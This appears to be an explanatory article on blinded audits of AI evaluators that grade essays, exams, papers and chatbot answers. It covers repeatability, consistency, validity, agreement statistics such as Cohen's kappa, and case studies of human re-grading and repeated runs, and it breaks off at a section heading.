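# Blinded audits of AI evaluators: testing for consistency, steering and self-preference

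## AI evaluators and the questions an audit asks

An AI evaluator is an AI system that grades, ranks or reviews material such as exam answers, research papers, job applications or the output of other AI systems. It is usually a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that responds to text with text. Research papers often call it an "LLM judge". In a blinded audit, the people testing an AI evaluator withhold some information from themselves or from the evaluator so that this information cannot affect the grades. They want to find out whether the evaluator applies the same standard to everything it grades.

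### From prompt to verdict

A prompt can turn a general-purpose language model into a grader. The prompt is the text the model receives before it replies, and for grading it usually contains instructions, a rubric (the list of qualities that earn marks) and the submitted item. The model's reply contains a verdict, which is a score, a label or a preference for one item over another. Users can grade for different qualities by rewriting the rubric, without changing the model.

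*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes its prompts in full. The prompt for scoring a single answer instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must first give a short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets so that software can extract the number.

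A prompt can also include a reference answer, which can make a large difference. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 gradings. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately beforehand, that number fell to 3.

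### One answer at a time, or two

Suppose a three-mark exam question asks why the Earth has seasons. The rubric gives one mark for the tilt of the Earth's axis, one for the stronger sunlight on whichever hemisphere leans towards the Sun, and one for saying that the other hemisphere has the opposite season. One student writes, "The Earth's axis is tilted, so in June the north leans towards the Sun and gets stronger light." Another writes only, "The Earth's axis is tilted."

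In pointwise grading, the evaluator receives one answer at a time. A sound evaluator would give the longer answer two marks and, in a separate run, the shorter answer one. In pairwise grading, the evaluator receives both answers and judges only that the longer one is better, which doesn't show how many marks either deserves. If two students both wrote that the Earth moves closer to the Sun in summer, the evaluator would still pick a winner or declare a tie, even though both should get zero.

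Pairwise grading scales poorly because *n* answers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 100 answers, pointwise grading takes 100 gradings, while comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons. Pairwise grading also allows position bias, which means favouring an item because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues warned that pointwise grading may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to change more than preferences do when a different model does the grading.

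The same team converted GPT-4's pointwise scores into preferences and compared them with its pairwise verdicts. On the opening questions of the test, the two methods agreed 97% of the time when both picked a winner. Agreement fell to 70% when the team included ties, among them pairs where GPT-4's preference changed with the order of the answers. The two methods therefore rarely picked opposite winners and disagreed mostly about which pairs were ties.

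### Where the practice came from and where it is now

Zheng and colleagues credit an earlier blog post of their own and several parallel papers with the idea of using a model to judge chatbots' answers, but theirs was the first systematic study and is the field's usual starting point. They wanted a way to grade open-ended answers, which have no answer key and are slow and expensive for humans to rate. The team wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from writing to maths, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers. On the first part of each question, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random choice would score 50% without ties and 33% with them. The models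 are long out of date, but researchers still rely on the argument that a model can stand in for people if it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other.

By 2026 the practice had reached scientific peer review on a large scale. AAAI-26, a major conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced all the reviews in under 24 hours, for less than a dollar a paper. Each AI review appeared beside at least two human ones, carried no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

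The use of AI models as evaluators began with benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems, and is now routine there. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on building more consistent evaluators, calls it "a practical paradigm for model evaluation". The AAAI-26 team also used an AI evaluator to check its own reviewing system. A language model planted one known flaw in each of 783 copies of published papers. The reviewing system, its five intermediate stages and a simpler one-prompt reviewer then produced 5,481 reviews. Another model judged whether each review had identified the planted flaw. By its count, the full system caught 64% of the flaws and the simple reviewer 43%. Since language models planted the flaws, wrote the reviews and graded them, the 21-point gain is only as reliable as the judge's grading.

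Adoption in education is more uneven. No More Marking, a British organisation that assesses school pupils' writing, had used AI judges for a year by April 2026 (Christodoulou and Wheadon, *The black box of AI assessment*, 2026). British universities are at an earlier stage. Jisc, the agency that supports digital technology in UK colleges and universities, described three parallel pilots of AI marking and feedback tools for the 2025–26 academic year in *EduMark AI* (2025). In a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, reported by the American education news site K-12 Dive, nearly 60% of teachers had no guidance on using AI to grade, give feedback or supplement instruction.

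### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An audit can test an evaluator's repeatability, which is how often the same evaluator gives the same verdict on the same item under the same conditions. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an identical prompt can produce a score of 7 one day and 6 the next.

One question in an audit is whether the evaluator is consistent, meaning that it applies the same standard to every item and its verdicts change only when relevant features change. Repeatability is only one part of consistency. An evaluator can give each essay the same mark on every run and still give higher marks to essays in a particular typeface.

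One question is whether an evaluator's verdicts are valid, which means that they track the quality they are supposed to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon illustrate this with a ten-word spelling test. Different markers will give a child the same score, but the score is a poor measure of how well the child writes.

A bathroom scale shows why answering the first question does not answer the third. Suppose a scale always reads two kilograms too high. If a person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it ten times, it shows 72 each time, so its readings are perfectly repeatable but wrong. The scale is also consistent, since it adds the same two kilograms for everybody, in the bathroom or the kitchen. It would rank a family correctly by weight, but it would disqualify a 69-kilogram boxer from a 70-kilogram class. Repeat weighings cannot expose the error, but checking the scale against an outside reference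 can, such as a weight already known to be 20 kilograms.

AI evaluators can similarly score work too high. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research with that finding. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a starker case from peer review, in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using prompts built from the conference's own reviewer guidelines. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. Some of that gap may arise because a conference has limited room, while the models had no target acceptance rate. But an evaluator that accepts every paper will give the same verdict each time it reviews one, and that verdict will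 be useless for choosing between papers.

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a University of Cambridge research project, compares repeatability with validity most directly. The project used 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three English universities, according to the University of Cambridge. To test repeatability, three AI models each re-marked a sample of 100 essays over five days. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 98% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 84%. To test validity, the researchers combined the three models' marks and compared the resulting degree band (First, Upper Second and so on) with the one human examiners had awarded. The bands matched for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

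Unlike the scale's two-kilogram error, these errors could not be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount, because the models bunched their marks towards the middle. On average, they marked essays that humans had given 75 several points lower, and essays that humans had given 50 several points higher. The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to essays with a wider vocabulary, although these features had almost no relation to the human marks. This also looks like a failure of consistency, but the correlation cannot establish that length itself caused the higher marks.

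As OpRaise acknowledges, an examiner's mark is an imperfect measure of an essay's quality, and two examiners often agree only moderately. At Cambridge, after a correction for chance, AI and human marks agreed about as closely as one would expect two humans' marks to. For essays, then, asking "is it right?" in practice means asking whether the mark matches the judgment of people we trust.

The three questions also need different evidence. An auditor can test repeatability by submitting the same item twice, and consistency by changing something irrelevant, such as the typeface, and checking whether the verdict changes. Neither test requires knowing the correct grade. Testing validity requires an outside standard, such as a fresh grade from a human expert or a deliberately planted flaw, which the AAAI-26 team used.

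### Who takes part, and what to hide from them

Blinding a grader or auditor means withholding information that could sway their judgment but has no bearing on quality, such as the author's name or a score someone else has already given. The grader still sees the question and the rubric, which are needed for grading. For example, visitors to Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that Zheng and colleagues introduced alongside MT-Bench, put one question to two unnamed chatbots, vote for the better reply, and learn the names only after voting. Blinding can also be partial. At AAAI-26, authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities, but both could tell which review came from the AI. The survey respondents, who rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, therefore knew which kind they were rating. Removing a label doesn't always hide the source either. In the OpRaise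 study, AI feedback was three to eight times as long as human feedback, which would make it easy to recognize. When the two were the same length, focus-group participants found it difficult to tell them apart.

An audit involves four parties, and each calls for different blinding.

| Party | Role | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Produces the item; may be a person or an AI system | The exact grading prompt, and which items the audit will sample |
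| AI evaluator | Returns the verdict | The author's identity, earlier scores, and what will follow from the verdict |
| Auditor | Tests the evaluator, for example by re-grading its items | The AI's verdict, the author's identity, and which version of an altered item is the original |
| Analyst | Calculates agreement and error from the collected grades | Which column of grades came from the AI and which from people, until the calculations are final |

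In a small audit, one person may do two of these jobs, which removes some of the blinding. An auditor who re-grades fifty essays and later analyses the results will recognise their own column of marks. Giving the spreadsheet to a colleague to analyse, with the columns labelled X and Y, solves this with little extra work.

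## Re-grading by people who have not seen the AI's verdicts

The most direct test of an AI evaluator's validity is to have competent people regrade the same items and see where they disagree with it. The test works only if they grade independently of the AI, so much of the procedure is meant to keep its verdicts hidden from them until they finish.

1. Write down the question, the measure of agreement and the result that would count as a failure.
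2. Draw a random sample of items, including items that the AI rejected or marked low.
3. Remove the AI's verdicts and comments, and shuffle the items.
4. Have people grade the items with the same rubric the AI received. Give at least some items to two people, who work separately.
5. Lock the grades by saving a dated copy that nobody can edit.
6. Put the human and AI grades side by side.

### Setting the limits in advance

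Auditors who pick a threshold for acceptable agreement after seeing the result can easily pick one that the result meets. For example, an agreement rate of 85% looks good to someone who hoped for 70% but not to someone who hoped for 95%.

Texas sets limits in advance on how far its scoring engine may differ from human scorers. The engine grades written answers in the state's school tests, known as STAAR. It is a narrower system than a chatbot, and its developers train it separately for each question on answers that people have already scored. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* lists the conditions under which the developers flag a question as poorly scored. One is that the engine's rate of agreement with the final human score is more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which two humans agree with each other. Another is that the engine's average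 score differs from the human average by more than 0.15 standard deviations. This second check can catch an engine that is slightly too harsh on everyone, which could pass the first.

The plan should also specify how to combine grades from several people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI evaluators in medicine, describes an evaluator that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time. Agreement with at least one expert becomes more likely as experts are added, so an auditor who chooses between the two standards after seeing the results can make an evaluator look much better or worse.

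### Sampling accepted and rejected work

Suppose an AI evaluator accepts 100 of 1,000 submissions. Auditors re-grade all 100 accepted submissions and a random 100 of the 900 rejected ones. They accept 80 from the first group and 5 from the second.

The auditors looked at every item the AI accepted but only one in nine of those it rejected. They found 80 good items among the accepted ones and 5 among the rejected ones. Each rejected item in the sample represents nine, so those 5 represent about 45 good items. Adding up the sample without this adjustment would overstate the share of good work the AI found, giving 94% (80 of 85).

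| AI's verdict | Items | Re-graded | Auditors would accept | Weight | Estimated good items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Reject | 900 | 100 | 5 | 9 | 45 |

The AI found 80 of about 125 good items, or 64%. The estimate that it missed 45 is based on only five items, so the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 100. Each re-graded item's weight is the number of items in its group divided by the number that the auditors re-graded from that group.

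Weighting can also make the AI look better. The auditors and the AI agree on 175 of the 200 sampled items (87.5%), but weighting raises the agreement rate to 93.5% because most submissions are easy rejections. The same evaluator still misses over a third of the good work. An audit of an evaluator that screens applications should report both the agreement rate and the share of good work missed, since the second is what matters to a good applicant.

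### Appeals catch errors in one direction

Many organisations already re-grade work when someone appeals. In the example above, the AI wrongly accepted 20 items, and the people who submitted them have no reason to appeal. Auditors who re-grade only appealed rejections can therefore find some of the 45 wrong rejections but none of the wrong acceptances. Every error they find would make the AI look too harsh, even if it had wrongly accepted 300 items. They also can't estimate the number of wrong rejections, because people who appeal are not a random sample of people who were rejected.

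Texas allows such appeals, in which a human rescores the answer. Its rules make them even more one-sided, because the new score can raise the result but not lower it. Each appeal costs $50 unless the score changes. The Dallas Morning News reported in *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) that 35% of the 5,420 tests the Dallas school district sent back received higher scores. Statewide, the figure was 28% of roughly 21,600.

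Unbiased disagreement between the engine and the human rescorers could produce these numbers. Suppose the two are equally strict but differ on 60% of essays, with the rescorers giving half of those a higher score and half a lower one. Under the Texas rule, 30% of the scores would rise and none would fall. Districts also choose which tests to appeal, and a state official told one superintendent that districts usually send those with a reasonable chance of changing.

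About 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent back received higher scores, whereas unbiased disagreement on a random sample could raise at most half. Either the engine was too harsh on young children's essays or the district was very good at picking out essays that had been scored too low, and the appeals don't show which. When several districts sued over the scoring, Chief Justice Scott Brister ruled against them and noted that rescoring shows whether the machine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

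In spring 2024 the engine scored about 9.7 million reading and writing answers, and human scorers independently graded more than a quarter of them as a routine check. According to the Texas Education Agency, these scorers were blinded, since they did not receive the engine's score. It is unclear whether the same is true for appeals. The agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that appeals go to human scorers but does not say whether those scorers see the first score.

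The state drew just under 10% of answers at random and separately sent people the answers the engine had scored with low confidence. The engine should be judged on the random sample, because mixing in the low-confidence answers without weighting would make it look worse than it is, just as oversampling accepted items made the AI in the example look better.

The agency reports that every question met its limits on the full random sample. But the developers retrained the engine during the testing period on human scores from part of that sample, so some of the agreement comes from answers the engine had already trained on. They held back about 15% of the retraining data to test the engine, which gives a fairer comparison.

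### Why graders should not see the verdict

A grader who knows that the AI gave an essay 8 out of 10 is more likely to give it an 8 too. This is most likely to happen in borderline cases, where two grades are defensible and a small influence can decide between them.

Researchers have measured a similar effect in clinical trials. In some trials, two assessors judge the same patients, but only one assessor knows who received the new treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. For each assessor's results, the team calculated the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds without it, known as the odds ratio. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded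 assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). At that average, if blinded assessors reported an odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, unblinded assessors would report about 0.51.

The bias was hard to spot in the agreement figures. In the 12 trials with data, the two assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias entirely. So few errors had a large effect because they tended to go in the same direction. Fairly high agreement between graders in an audit is therefore no evidence that blinding was unnecessary.

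The same group then studied 16 trials that used rating scales, which are closer to marking an essay, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013). Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 68%, with a wide uncertainty range of 14% to 230%.

Other research has found no effect. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covers 858 trials and finds that estimates of side effects were the same with and without blinded assessors. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pools four earlier analyses that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, and also finds practically no difference. Both papers compare blinded trials with unblinded ones, which can differ in many other ways. Hróbjartsson's group compared blinded and unblinded assessments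 of the same patients, which is a cleaner design. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, rates the certainty of evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials.

The evidence from medicine applies to grading only by analogy. The unblinded assessors knew the treatment and often had reason to hope it worked, but they had not seen an earlier verdict. Hróbjartsson's group excluded trials in which the assessors could see each other's results. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different for a teacher who sees an AI's mark. But hiding the mark usually takes very little effort, so it is justified even without a precise estimate of the bias.

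### Agreement beyond chance

Once the grades are locked, the auditor can compare them. Suppose the auditor and the AI have each judged 200 items, drawn at random from everything the AI graded:

| | Auditor accepts | Auditor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accepts | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| AI rejects | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of 200 items, or 85%. But two graders who both reject most items will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

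kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two graders would reach if they kept their own acceptance rates but assigned verdicts at random. The AI accepts 25% of items and the auditor 20%, so by chance they would both accept 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% and both reject 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, for an expected agreement of 65%. They actually agreed on 85% of items, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57, which means they achieved 57% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

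Kappa does not show the direction of the errors. Swapping the 20 and the 10 in the table would leave kappa unchanged, although the AI would go from too lenient to too strict. Auditors should therefore always report the table with kappa. If they sampled accepted and rejected items at different rates, they also need to weight the counts before calculating kappa. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, kappa is 0.75 from the raw sample and about 0.68 after weighting.

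Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all items deserve the same verdict. Suppose two graders both reject 188 of 200 items, both accept 2, and disagree on the other 10, with each grader accepting five. They agree 95% of the time, but expected agreement is already about 93%, so kappa is only 0.26. For this reason *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which deliberately uses lopsided test sets, omits kappa and reports raw agreement with two alternatives. One of them, PABAK, always sets expected agreement at 50% when there are two possible verdicts. It avoids the problem, but it is only raw agreement on a different scale and adds no information. A better remedy is to report how often the graders agreed on the rare verdict. Here, each grader accepted seven items, and only two of those were the same.

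For marks on a scale, auditors often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The usual version squares the difference between the two marks, so a three-mark difference counts nine times as much as a one-mark difference. Texas uses this version and also requires that the engine's weighted kappa with the final human score be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.

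### Twenty-one evaluators against human labels

The simplest way to blind human graders is to have them grade before the AI does. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from nine companies as evaluators, collecting about 541,000 judgments. One of their three test sets was MT-Bench, the chatbot questions described earlier. Its human verdicts date from 2023, before any of the 21 models was released, so the human graders could not have seen the models' verdicts.

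On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by about 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 85% raw agreement. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well AI evaluators discriminate between good and bad answers.

Correcting for chance probably explains only part of this gap. If two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, which accounts for 15 of the 34 points in Gemini's gap. The rest seems to come from items that humans had called a tie, which the team left out when calculating raw agreement but apparently kept in for kappa. On RewardBench, a test set without ties, the same model had 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, about what the formula predicts.

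A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is also low mostly because it is hard to say which of two chatbot answers is better. The agreement rates that Zheng and colleagues reported with ties counted correspond to kappas of roughly 0.49 between GPT-4 and humans and 0.45 between one human and another. The 21 newer models scored between 0.38 and 0.51, so most of them agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

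Results on one test set were a poor guide to results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. On MT-Bench the models' kappas lay within 14 points of each other, while on JudgeBench they spread over 60. An organisation that wants to know whether an AI can grade the organisation's exams should therefore re-grade those exams, because a score published for a different test set may not predict how well the AI grades them.

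The study also found that two evaluators, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, were unreliable despite scoring above 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability, because both had a strong position bias. A model that sees every pair of answers in both orders should pick the first answer half the time. Qwen was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by only 0.2. The team had predicted that three newer reasoning models would each be off by less than 5 points, but only one was.

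If the AI favors an answer because of its position in a pair, a human re-grade would show disagreement but not the cause. When the AI grades in pairs, auditors should therefore collect its verdicts in both orders before making any comparisons.

### An exam marked by hand first

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, followed most of the protocol in a real course. Sixty students in a computer graphics class at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia agreed to let an AI grade their handwritten midterm, which was worth 20 marks and mixed Arabic with English. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a Claude model work with files on a computer, graded the papers using Claude Opus 4.6. It split them among ten copies of the model and finished in about 45 minutes.

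AlGhamdi, who taught the course, graded 35 of the papers on 19 and 20 April, with the students' names covered. The AI did not start grading until 22 April. Twenty of the 35 papers served to measure agreement. AlGhamdi picked these by taking every third paper in the pile, a rule chosen before knowing which students would consent. The other 15 served mainly to test whether the AI would repeat its grades a week later.

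On the 20 papers, the published correlation between human and AI totals is 0.97. But correlation is not affected by constant differences, so it would be just as high if the AI had added three marks to every paper. On average, the AI gave 0.68 marks more than the human. For about 95% of papers, the AI's total should fall between 0.7 marks below the human's and 2 marks above it. With grade boundaries at 10, 14 and 17 marks, a two-mark difference can easily change a student's grade.

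Agreement depended heavily on the type of question, which the good overall correlation would not have shown. Weighted kappa was 0.98 for multiple choice and between 0.65 and 0.74 for written answers, drawings, analysis and evaluation. On two parts of a question about screen refresh rates, it dropped to 0.26 and 0.15, even though the marks matched exactly on more than half of the papers.

All of these figures have a flaw that the fifth step of the protocol would have prevented. After comparing the two sets of grades, AlGhamdi reviewed some of the disagreements, changed 11 human grades and 7 AI grades, and calculated the published statistics from the changed grades. Eight of the 11 human changes raised the mark to match the AI's. AlGhamdi could see both grades when making these changes, so the comparison was no longer blinded. The changes may well be right. In one case the AI had given a mark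 for an answer the student had crossed out, and in several others it had rewarded the right vocabulary without the right explanation. But correcting the AI's mistakes before calculating the statistics makes it look more accurate than it was.

AlGhamdi published the full list of changes, so their effect can be calculated. The AI's marks were 1.13 higher than the original grades but only 0.68 higher than the revised ones. On the other 15 papers, whose grades nobody changed, the gap was 1.18 marks in the first run and 1.37 in the second, so a little over one mark out of 20 is the better estimate. Reviewing disagreements is still worthwhile because it revealed how the AI goes wrong, but the results belong in a separate analysis next to the locked grades.

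The study's other weakness is that it had only one human grader. AlGhamdi wrote the exam, the marking scheme and the AI's instructions, and no colleague knew the course well enough to grade the exam independently. So when the marks on the refresh-rate question differ, the AI may have misread the answers, or the marking scheme may be so loose that two lecturers would also have disagreed. Having a second person grade even ten papers would have helped show which explanation was right.

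### How often people disagree with each other

Peer review gives a sense of how often human judges disagree about the same work. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of them. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the figure was 23%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

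If each committee accepts about a quarter of papers, they would agree on 62.5% of them by chance, so raw agreement of 74% and 77% gives kappas of about 0.31 and 0.39. An AI evaluator with a kappa of 0.57, as in the worked example, would agree with an auditor considerably better than these committees agreed with each other.

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments on peer review and argues that reviewers have to predict the value of work that nobody can yet judge fully, and that specialists notice different things. He concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable papers than at ranking good ones. Auditors should therefore demand high agreement with human reviewers when an AI only screens out hopeless submissions, since people mostly agree on those. When it chooses among strong papers,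 they can't expect it to match one committee more closely than a second committee would.

An AI that disagrees with people as often as they disagree with each other still isn't interchangeable with a human. Different committees make different mistakes, so a good paper that one rejects has a fair chance with the next. If every conference used the same AI, they would all reject the kinds of paper it undervalues. Auditors should therefore count the AI's disagreements with people and also check whether they share a pattern, such as a topic or a writing style.

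### Checking that the blind held

A blind can fail without anyone noticing. A file name may contain the word "accepted", the items may still be in order of the AI's score, or a colleague may mention how harsh the AI has been. Knowing how the sample was chosen can also influence auditors. In the example of 1,000 submissions, auditors who know that half of their items come from the AI's accepted pile may feel they ought to accept about half, so nobody should tell them the proportion. Some items cannot be blinded because they display the AI's verdict.

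Medical researchers test blinding by asking assessors to guess the information withheld from them. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial in which assessors' guesses about who had received the intervention were related to who actually had, possibly because participants had accidentally revealed this in conversation.

Raters can guess correctly which system produced an item even when nothing has leaked. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) used experts' preferences to guide an AI model that proposes new crystals. A blinded rater then compared pairs of crystals, one from the guided model and one from the original, and preferred the guided one 65% of the time, excluding ties. If someone had asked this rater to guess which crystal came from the guided model, always choosing the preferred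 one would have been right in 65% of those pairs, even under a perfect blind. Ties would be more informative, because the rater had no preference to go on and should have guessed right only about half the time if the blind held.

The same reasoning applies when people re-grade an AI's work. After locking each grade, the auditor can guess what the AI gave. A blinded auditor will often guess that the AI agreed with them, and with a good AI that guess will usually be correct, so the guesses to check are those on items where the two disagreed. In the 200-item example there were 30 such items, and an auditor who always guessed agreement would be wrong about all of them. An auditor who guessed the AI's verdict correctly on 20 of them probably had some other information. The source may be a leak or just familiarity with the AI's habits, such as giving long answers higher grades, so the auditor should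 write down a reason with each guess. If the reason points to a leak, someone else needs to grade those items.

The plan should include this check from the start, and the published audit should explain who held the AI's verdicts and when the graders could first see them. Medical trials often omit such details. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported that the assessors were blinded, but five did not say how they maintained the blinding.

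## Grading the same work again

Re-grading by people takes expert time, but testing repeatability requires only the evaluator. The auditor sends it the same item, rubric and settings several times and counts how often the verdict changes. Each request should start a new conversation, because a model may repeat its earlier verdict if that verdict is in the conversation.

Suppose an evaluator marks the same essay ten times, giving it a 7 nine times and a 6 once. The auditor could report this in four ways.

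| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs that gave the most common mark | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Pairs of runs that gave the same mark | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| All ten runs identical | No |
| All ten runs within one mark of each other | Yes |

All four are correct, so a claim that an evaluator is "90% consistent" means little without the measure used and the number of runs. The number of runs matters because each extra run is another chance for a mark to differ from the rest.

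When an evaluator ranks items, auditors can compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between an item's two positions, *n* is the number of items and there are no ties, then:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. With four essays, swapping two adjacent ones gives 0.8. If the top essay drops to third and the two below it each move up a place, the squared differences in rank are 4, 1 and 1, and the correlation is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

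### Why identical requests get different answers

The most familiar cause of inconsistent grades is random sampling. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most likely word, but replies can still differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, graded the same answers repeatedly with two small OpenAI models and found that removing the random draw reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

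Much of the remaining variation probably comes from server load. A provider's computers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the computers are. A different batch size can change the order in which they add numbers, and because they round as they add, a different order can change the last digits of the result. This can change which word the model picks only when two words are almost equally likely, but one different word can alter everything the model writes after it, including the verdict.

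The model can also change without notice. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) found that model names containing a date kept pointing to the same version, while undated names could move to a new one. Even a dated name fixes only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Zhu and Zhang cite a warning in Anthropic's documentation that changes to the surrounding systems can still produce "minor differences in observable behavior".

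Some providers attach a code to each reply that identifies the system behind it, but these codes are a poor guide to repeatability, so an auditor has to measure it directly. OpenAI's replies carried 19 different codes in one day of testing, and pairs of replies with the same code agreed slightly less often (85%) than pairs with different codes (88%). DeepSeek's code never changed, but about 12% of its rankings changed when repeated.

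### An audit of 52,988 requests

Zhu and Zhang originally planned to study whether a model could predict, from partly finished working, if a solution to an arithmetic problem would turn out to be correct. Before using the model's judgments, they required it to reproduce them, and they wrote down the pass marks in advance. The model failed two such tests, so they published an audit of the failure instead. The project made 52,988 request attempts, but the two results below rest on only 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

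In one test, Zhu and Zhang ranked four solutions by the model's estimate of the probability that each was correct. When they repeated the measurement in the same session, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required.

The estimates themselves had barely moved, with a median change of 0.7 of a percentage point. The rankings changed so much because the solutions were nearly tied. In a typical group, the two closest estimates differed by less than a billionth. In about 84% of the tasks, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, which left almost nothing to rank. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of tasks created this problem. They also simulated a design with 748,000 requests, and it failed the test in all 500 attempts, because repetition cannot separate solutions that are really tied. The 0.40 therefore reflects the difficulty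 of ranking near-identical work, and we should not expect such a low figure for essays of clearly different quality.

The other test is more relevant to ordinary grading. In each request, a model ranked ten solutions in a single reply. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of these requests, byte for byte. The model returned exactly the same ranking 78 times, short of the required 99. This measure is strict because a single swap among the ten solutions counts as a failure. The top choice stayed the same in 95 of the repeats, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. An organisation could reasonably call this evaluator fairly stable if it only needs a winner, but not if it publishes the full ranking.

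Waiting a day between sessions did not explain the disagreement. In a follow-up, median agreement was 80.5% between sessions on the same day and 80.0% between sessions on different days. Changing provider did not help much. Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests to models from DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and Alibaba, and median same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

To test the effect of server load, they ran a downloadable model on their own server, with software meant to give the same result whatever the batch size. Repeated rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle and 89.3% of the time with eight other streams of requests running, so disagreement rose about eightfold. These figures exclude malformed replies. If those count as disagreements, agreement fell from 92.8% to 83.0%.

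Load alone can therefore make an evaluator about as unstable as the commercial services, at least for one model on one machine. Zhu and Zhang do not claim that load causes the commercial services' instability, since they cannot determine the cause from outside. They also do not use their figures to rank the providers' quality or to infer what happens inside the models, and they do not conclude that AI evaluators are unusable.

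Their pass marks were too high, which was part of the problem. None of the commercial services they tried came close to 99%, and a pilot with about 2% of the requests would have shown this. Auditors should still set pass marks before the main audit, but only after a small repeat test shows what is achievable.

### Research papers graded up to ten times

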